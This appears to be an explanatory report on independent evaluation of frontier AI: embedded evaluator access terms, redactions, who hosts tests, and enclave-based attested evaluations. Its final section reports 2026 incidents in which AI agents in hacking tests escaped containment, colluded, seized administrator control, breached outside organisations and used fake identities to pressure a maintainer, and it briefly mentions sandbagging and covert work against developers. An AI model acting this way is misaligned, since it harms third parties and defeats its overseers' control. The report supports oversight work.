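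OpenAI had not allowed even that in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring. The researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected more openness in future. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

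Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "editorial control", which can refer to the wording of a report or to the facts in it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and other non-public information. Each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but none had to approve the report itself. METR could therefore publish any conclusion it reached, but not always the evidence for it. It also removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The right to mark omissions matters almost as much to readers as the right to choose the words, because otherwise they can't tell whether evidence was withheld or never existed.

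### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares.

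OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Apollo will send a team of six to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and, under a preliminary agreement, test its monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

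The most detailed terms are METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods | METR: checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one run. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
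| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | A first phase, with two assessments intended for METR |
| Choice of staff to interview | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects them; Apollo can suggest names | Assessors can ask to speak to people whom OpenAI has not approved in advance |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
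| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees say | Allowed after redaction; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to disclose limits | Can describe redactions and dispute them publicly | Can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Can disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions, by OpenAI's account of its usual practice |

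METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the September pledges. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* compares the terms to bank supervision, as Anthropic itself did. Reports differ on how the terms treat customer data, privileged material and model architecture. NDTV reports that these are off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes similar categories as grounds for redaction. The difference matters for architecture, because an evaluator who has seen a design can judge whether it bears on a risk, even if the public can't read about it.

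Apollo can see less of OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, threatens security or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but if Apollo has never seen the information, it may not be able to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

OpenAI's choice of interviewees limits what Apollo can infer from them. Suppose that 5 of 100 engineers know that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo picked 20 engineers at random, it would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. If OpenAI picks the 20, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. OpenAI might well pick the best-informed people, and Apollo would then learn more than from a random sample. But if none of them mentions a problem, Apollo can't treat that as evidence that there was none.

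Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also means that a remark with no written record to support it can reach the public only with OpenAI's agreement, and such remarks are one of the main reasons to talk to staff.

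### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The assessors also face two restrictions that an ordinary employee does not. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team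 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is reasonable for a pilot, and Slack would be hard to open up safely. Charnock and colleagues note that such channels mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business strategy, and that staff may move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they know evaluators are reading. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to be involved when an employee who isn't on the list wants to raise a concern.

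The dispute became more serious because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI told NPR in the programme's defence that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. The story doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed them over this issue. Whatever the reason, Apollo's own announcement confirms the main restrictions in the access terms they criticised.

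### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic shows how much redaction can keep from readers, even when an evaluator has unusually good access. METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the research. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

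METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal, and that the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision. He said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which he shared. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was causing the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. It could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised that the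 company would publish its own analysis.

The road-map argument is strongest for technical details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. A competitor could use those details, and the public can know that development is accelerating without them. The argument is weaker for estimates of how large the acceleration is, because nobody could learn how to achieve it from a number alone. Commercial sensitivity could justify redacting both, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Some of the redacted evidence may have contained both kinds of information, and only someone who has read the full report can tell whether Anthropic redacted the right parts.

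McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, so it isn't a direct test of the October terms. It does show how much the definition of a permitted redaction matters. Amodei's September proposal would have let companies redact commercially sensitive information as well as security-sensitive and privileged material. If "commercially sensitive" covers whatever makes research faster, it could cover most of the evidence on a question like this one. The narrower categories reported in October might not allow the same redactions, unless Anthropic counted the details as model architecture.

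### Trade secrets, security and evidence that readers can check

The companies have good reason to be concerned, because an embedded evaluator sees unreleased models and the weak points in their safeguards, and can overhear things unrelated to the evaluation. Publishing an unpatched flaw in a monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade that monitor.

Working on site can nevertheless be safer than working remotely. A remote evaluator with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker could steal them. An on-site evaluator can use a supervised laptop that never leaves the building. The company can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, if this rule is strict enough, evaluators could in some respects be less likely to leak secrets than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

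These precautions limit what an evaluator can take away, but they don't solve the problem of what the public can check, since the report is meant to be published. When the evidence is redacted but the conclusion is left in, readers have to trust an evaluator that depends on the company for its next invitation. Readers can still learn something from METR's conclusion, because METR had seen the evidence and complained publicly about the redactions. But nobody outside the two organisations has read the full analysis, so other researchers can't find mistakes in it.

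Two measures would reduce the loss without revealing secrets to competitors. A second body, such as an independent auditor or a government agency, could read the full report in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The company could also release some of the redacted material later, once it had fixed the flaws or the methods had lost their commercial value. Neither measure would make the evidence public immediately, but readers would no longer have to rely on one evaluator's word.

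### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test a provider's public products without asking permission, which lets them choose their own questions and publish whatever they find. But the provider may close their accounts or take legal action, particularly if they were trying to make a model produce dangerous material.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for people who test AI in good faith: a legal one that would protect them from reprisals in court, and a technical one that would protect their accounts from suspension. Participants in a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection for outside evaluators. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the US agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their published rules as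 authorised and commit not to sue over it.

Safe harbours are harder to design for AI because a researcher probing a model for help with a cyberattack can look exactly like an attacker. A provider therefore needs a way to tell them apart, such as advance registration or rules about what testers may do with dangerous output. If the provider alone decides who is acting in good faith, it regains much of the control the safe harbour was supposed to remove. The provider's promise also binds only the provider, so it wouldn't protect a researcher whose test damaged someone else's system.

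Uninvited testers also can't see checkpoints, training records or models that a company uses only internally, so they could not have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring or measured the pace of its research. But they can check a company's claims about the products it sells, and the company can't choose which testers do so.

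## Who should run the machines on which a model is tested?

A researcher who tests a public product without an invitation chooses the questions, but the model still runs on the provider's computers. The provider can record every question, change the software between the researcher and the model, or later withdraw the model. An invited evaluator who works through the provider's API is in much the same position. In both cases the provider is the host and can affect the result without changing the test.

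### What the host controls

A host can watch a test, cut it short or withhold the logs. Because it supplies the computing power, it also limits how many attempts the test can include. An evaluator given little computing power could easily miss behaviour as rare as Astra's falsified data labels. If the host ends access, the evaluator may be unable to repeat the test after the provider updates the model.

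The evaluator usually chooses the harness, but the harness has to work with the software the host makes available, and it can change a score a great deal. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features determine how much of a long record of earlier steps the model keeps in its context.

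Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing Astra with a competitor's model. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fits only the higher score. But the higher score matters more when testing for dangerous capabilities, because people who misuse a model will use the best software they can get. An evaluator with only a generic harness could report that a model falls below a danger threshold that it would cross with its maker's own tools.

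Moving a model off its provider's servers to test it can lower its scores, even if the new host is honest, because some of the provider's features may work only on those servers. An outside host therefore needs the provider's supporting software as well as the weights, and a report should state which harness produced each score.

### Evaluators who design tests they can't run

Adan and colleagues studied how far control over a test's design can make up for a lack of control over the machines. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), divides design authority into two levels. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. An evaluator with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules.

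The framework was applied to public records of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. The table groups the projects by what the African participants controlled.

| African control | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no design authority, no infrastructure authority | 4 | None in one, minimal in one; not assessed in two where no African author had a design or analysis role |
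| Design authority only | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| Design authority and some infrastructure authority | 1 | Partial |
| Both | 2 | High |

The Uhura benchmark is an example of an evaluator having design authority without control of the machines. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English question sets into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It ran the tests through the companies' APIs with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access.

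The two projects with high independence needed little equipment. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of GPU time, paid for by a foundation grant, to study speech recognition. The SAfriSenti project, led by South African universities, combined university computers with paid cloud services and had no dedicated funding. Although a Barcelona team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card to test a model on ultrasound scans from five African countries, the African hospitals only supplied the images and had no part in the analysis.

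Across the twelve projects, design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues call this a documented pattern, not a statistical finding. They warn that it is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Under their coding rules, the result depends on the definition more than their warning suggests. A project rates as "partial" if it controls its design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone could withdraw, so a team without infrastructure authority could hardly have rated higher. They also count a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partial control. This distinction is reasonable, although grants can also run out.

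The study's evidence on joint testing is more informative because it shows how institutions with ample funding divide the work when they are free to share it. The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The network has ten institutes, and the United States missed the last exercise, so there are 29 records, each covering one institute in one exercise. Seven of these are nearly empty because the report on the first exercise names only the three institutes that led it.

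In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. For the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. Four institutes besides the leaders contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models. Canada's similar position suggests that national income doesn't fully explain this. Either country may have chosen to specialise, but the reports don't establish whether it did.

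This division also affects who can correct errors. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise a wrong score in Kiswahili, but the scoring rules belonged to the lead institutes, and no record shows that Kenya has the right to rerun even its own tasks. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, which would let the people who notice a fault test a correction. They don't claim that the division of authority caused the scoring errors.

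### Four possible hosts

Choosing a host is easy when the provider has already published the weights, but every option carries some risk when the model is closed. The institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B in their first joint exercise, and Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the multilingual part of the second. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models, so the institutes could host them without gaining access to anything secret.

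| Host | Exposure of the weights | Secrecy of the test questions | Ability to repeat the test | Risk of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | No new copy | Provider can read them | Until the provider ends access or retires the model | Provider controls the model and the logs, and has a stake in the score |
| Evaluator | A new copy, perhaps with weaker protection | Evaluator keeps them | As long as it may keep the weights and can afford the computing | Provider can't easily check the evaluator's record |
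| Government body | A new copy, attractive to foreign spies | Hidden from the provider | Depends on its budget and mandate | Little commercial motive, but possible political pressure |
| Neutral host | A new copy | Host can read them | Depends on contracts with both sides | No direct stake, but both sides have to trust it |

The provider is the safest host for the model's weights but the worst for the evaluator's secret questions, because the questions reach it as plain text through an ordinary API. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping them, but the evaluator can't check whether it complies, and questions can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

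Suppose a model would answer 60% of a 1,000-question test correctly, but 200 of the questions leak into its training data. If it then gets all 200 right and 60% of the rest, its score rises to 68% without any gain in ability. In a safety test, a leak could teach the model to refuse the exact requests in the test while still helping with slightly different ones. The evaluator would have to replace its questions, which is expensive if experts in biology or hacking wrote them.

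If the evaluator hosts the model, the test questions are safe but the weights are more exposed. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where nobody could recall them. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Developers have good reason to refuse, because a stolen copy could harm them far more than a contaminated benchmark harms an evaluator.

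A government body can offer stronger physical security than a small non-profit, and it doesn't need the provider as a customer. But it would hold another copy of the weights, and companies may not want to give one to a state that could use the model for its own purposes. A neutral host avoids some of these conflicts, though there may be few neutral candidates with enough suitable chips. Google, for example, rents computers to other companies but also develops its own models.

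The best choice therefore depends on which asset would be harder to replace. A one-off test whose questions the evaluator plans to publish anyway can run on the provider's machines, as long as the evaluator gets the full logs. If the evaluator wants to keep a test secret and use it for years, a promise from the provider is not enough protection.

### How much of the model an evaluator needs to see

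The risk also depends on how deeply the evaluator can inspect the model, wherever it runs. A taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to match levels of access to their risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the resulting framework, which is based on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts.

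The framework has three levels of access. At AL1, an evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers, but has only basic documentation. At AL2, the evaluator can also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and may be able to use its own data to train the model further. At AL3, the evaluator has full access to the weights, internal activity, training data and development records.

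Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it;
- manipulation of the model, for example by planting a hidden behaviour;
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- stolen login credentials;
- access that remains open after the evaluation ends.

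A matrix rates these risks for different kinds of access, and the framework assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow established security principles, such as giving each person the least access they need and setting an end date for it. Hurel and colleagues also call for common terms and access levels, shared standards for secure access, and regular revision as threats change.

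The framework suggests that access through an API can be less safe, and access to the weights less dangerous, than people commonly assume. Someone with AL1 access can question a model systematically and train a copy on its answers, and a stolen evaluator account can help an attacker reach something more valuable. AL3 access doesn't require the weights to leave the provider's machines, since an evaluator can inspect them there, as embedded evaluators may do. The depth of access and the choice of host are therefore separate decisions.

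The evidence behind the framework is limited. Hurel and colleagues call the severity ratings indicative, some of the threats are theoretical, and many of their real cases did not involve evaluators. They considered only closed models and private evaluators, so the framework gives little guidance on whether a government should host. Google supported the project, and company staff took part in the workshops. These limits do not make the list of risks wrong, but developers could use the list to justify refusing access unless someone also estimates what a shallower test would miss.

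### An attested evaluation, step by step

Protected hardware can keep both the weights and the questions secret. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the computer's operator can't read it. It also relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one number in a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A party can therefore publish the hash of a secret file and later prove which file it meant.

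An attested evaluation could work as follows:

1. The provider calculates a hash of the model's weights and gives it to the auditor. This commits the provider to one exact version.
2. The evaluator does the same for its questions and scoring code, before anyone has seen a result.
3. The host starts an enclave. The chip calculates hashes of the software running inside and signs them with a key that derives from secrets built into the chip.
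4. The provider and the evaluator each check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the software is the version they have agreed to trust. They then send in the weights and the tests, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
5. The enclave runs the tests and releases the result with an attestation, which links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. It then shuts down and erases its memory.
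6. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the first two steps. If anyone has swapped the model or edited the questions, they won't match.

The auditor can do this without seeing the weights or the questions. But a hash is meaningless until someone trustworthy has examined the file it was computed from. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the auditor and a regulator agree on the tests in advance, and the enclave's results go into a public log.

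Secret code is another problem, because it could copy the other party's files out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The enclave takes away most of the host's power. According to Trask and colleagues, the party that starts the enclave can do only one thing the other party cannot, which is switch it off. The provider could therefore host a test without being able to read the questions or alter the score, which reduces the need for a neutral host. But the provider could also use its control of the switch to refuse a second run. An evaluator that depends on the provider for machines still lacks infrastructure authority in Adan and colleagues' sense, even if every result is authentic.

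Both sides also have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues reason that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat a sound enclave. But researchers have broken enclaves through design flaws, including by measuring side effects of the encryption. The security analysis in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. This exclusion is significant here because the host has the machine in its own building. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also make secrets easier to steal, because breaking one enclave would be enough.

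Some mathematical methods don't require trust in a chip. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. However, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* concludes that such proofs require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, and that calculating directly on encrypted data is too slow by several orders of magnitude.

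### What the prototypes have achieved

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested an early version of its system with AISI and Anthropic. They ran GPT-2, a small, long-outdated model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Later prototypes have used more realistic models and tests.

| Prototype | Model | Hardware | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | Amazon enclave without a GPU | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU |
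| Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026 | Several large language models | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 GPU | Under 11% for common operations |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not published | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 GPU | Under 5%, a figure taken from an NVIDIA article of 2023 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their price list shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. At the speeds they measured, processing that many tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference came from having no GPU, and they expected a version with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as one with an unprotected GPU.

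Results from Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the penalty can be much smaller. Their system also handles datasets too large to fit in protected memory. It checks each record as it enters the enclave and combines the records' hashes into a total that doesn't depend on their order, so a program can sample the data at random and still prove which dataset it used. The system can attest to training and fine-tuning as well as evaluation.

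The pilot by Trask and colleagues came closest to a real dispute over access, because both sides had secrets that mattered to them. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it does not publish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these reserve questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted and scored the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

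Google was the provider, owned the cloud in which the enclave ran, and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation. When the cloud company also owns the model, the usual argument that it has no reason to collude against the evaluator is weak. The team couldn't replace all of Google's private code with open code, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and AVERI accepted them. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google.

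The pilot is therefore good evidence that a company and an evaluator can agree on such a procedure and that it guards against accidental leaks, but weaker evidence that it would stop a provider determined to cheat. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a greater obstacle than computing costs. The paper doesn't report the model's scores, so readers can't compare them with results from an ordinary test.

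Scale is another problem. The pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 25 such GPUs just to hold its weights. All the GPUs and the connections between them would need protection, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

### What a valid signature can't show

An attestation can be genuine even when the test is worthless. If the concern is practical help with a weapon but the questions measure general knowledge of chemistry, the enclave will produce an accurate score for the wrong ability. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* makes the same point about funding decisions, where an attestation can show that the right model processed the right document but not that the model's decision was good.

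A signature doesn't show that the evaluator drew out everything the model could do, either. Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores could have come with valid attestations, and an auditor who saw only the one for 62.7% would have had no sign that better software would produce 99.9%. A signature also wouldn't show that a model had recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The enclave records what happened, but somebody who knows the model still has to judge whether it was a serious attempt.

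Attestation could give outsiders the record of planned and completed tests they need to detect selective reporting, if the provider had to log every run. But the provider could still try tests first on its own unprotected machines and then log only those it expected to pass. Someone other than the provider would therefore have to set a rule for which tests are compulsory.

The attested model may also differ from the one customers use. Providers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or update it after testing. Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave to certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two can still behave differently. In their tests, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two also ran with different context sizes. Providers can also change the filters and instructions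 around a model, and a hash of the weights would not reveal those changes.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in enclaves as well. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and that model's score. For the largest models, this would require protected hardware on a scale that none of these prototypes has reached. An auditor could instead visit the provider's data centre from time to time and compare the hash of the weights in use with the one in the attestation. This would need very little computing, but the auditor would have to be able to choose the servers and the day.

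## Who answers when a test itself causes harm?

The host also has to keep the model inside the test. This matters most in tests of hacking ability, because the evaluator tells the model to break into something and usually switches off the safeguards that protect the public, to see what the model can do without them. If the test environment has a way out, the model can attack organisations that never agreed to take part, as several models did in 2026.

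### The 2026 cases side by side

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between the 11th and the 13th. They took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the METR and Redwood investigation, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

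OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

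Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, supplied the test environment in all three of Anthropic's incidents. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ComplexDiscovery treats that OpenAI case as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

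The fourth case involved a government evaluator, AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so no model had escaped.

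| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | Meta, and a separate OpenAI case | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta; OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Evaluator | OpenAI | Irregular and Anthropic | Irregular | AISI |
| Host of the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Not stated by Semafor | People outside challenged the code; AISI's security team traced it |
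| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic on 30 July | By 7 August | AISI on 4 August |
| Time from breach to disclosure | 5 days for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI | About three months or more for the earliest | Not stated by Semafor | 10 days |
| Investigators | OpenAI, advised by CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour | Anthropic with Irregular; METR review planned | Not stated by Semafor | AISI, working with Anthropic and OpenAI; METR review planned |

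Irregular devised the fictional targets and Anthropic wrote the instructions to Claude, so the two shared the evaluator's role. Neither Anthropic nor AISI said in its post whose servers ran the models, as distinct from the simulated networks the models were supposed to attack. None of the accounts describes an auditor who checked the containment before testing began.

Most of the long delays came before anyone noticed a breach. OpenAI went public a day after it linked the attack to its agents, Anthropic six days after identifying its three incidents, and AISI seven days after its alert. But a fourth Anthropic incident, in January, went undiscovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent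 researchers had found them.

### When nobody outside could see the warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

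Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this record that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

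The monitoring raised an alarm in June, but the people who judged it worked for OpenAI, which was running the test, and nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make. Given the same evidence, an outside host or auditor might also have let the test continue, but OpenAI would at least have had to give them a reason.

The alert that finally exposed the attack was about OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI had asked it, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal infrastructure and set off an alarm. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. AISI also caught its agents through general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving its network. Such monitoring exists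 to protect the host, so it can easily miss a model harming someone else.

The outside investigation did not establish why the June test went on. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July but left out how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims. The public account of the decision on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

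The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for broader investigations, in which outsiders would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. When a test has harmed someone, an investigator would also need to know who saw each alert and who had the power to stop the test.

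### When each party relies on the other

Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until the July review. Either company could have found it by testing the connection beforehand, watching the runs live or reading the logs more carefully.

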